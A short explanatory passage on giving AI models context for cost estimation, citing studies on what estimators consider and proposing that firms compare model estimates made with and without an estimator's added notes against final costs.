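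In Alhamed and Storer's study, a tester listed other considerations in estimating, including whether deployment is manual, how long it will take to learn about the task, and when team members are on holiday. Much of this is recorded, and a firm could give a model access to its code, staff calendar and past timesheets. Participants in Bui and colleagues' trial asked for agents that could read the source code and infrastructure.

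Other facts may never be written down, such as a customer's hesitation on the telephone or a quarrel between two programmers. Some are unknown until someone looks, like lead pipes under a bathroom floor. An estimator who learns such a fact can add a note to the job description, and the firm can run the model with and without the note and compare both estimates with the final cost.
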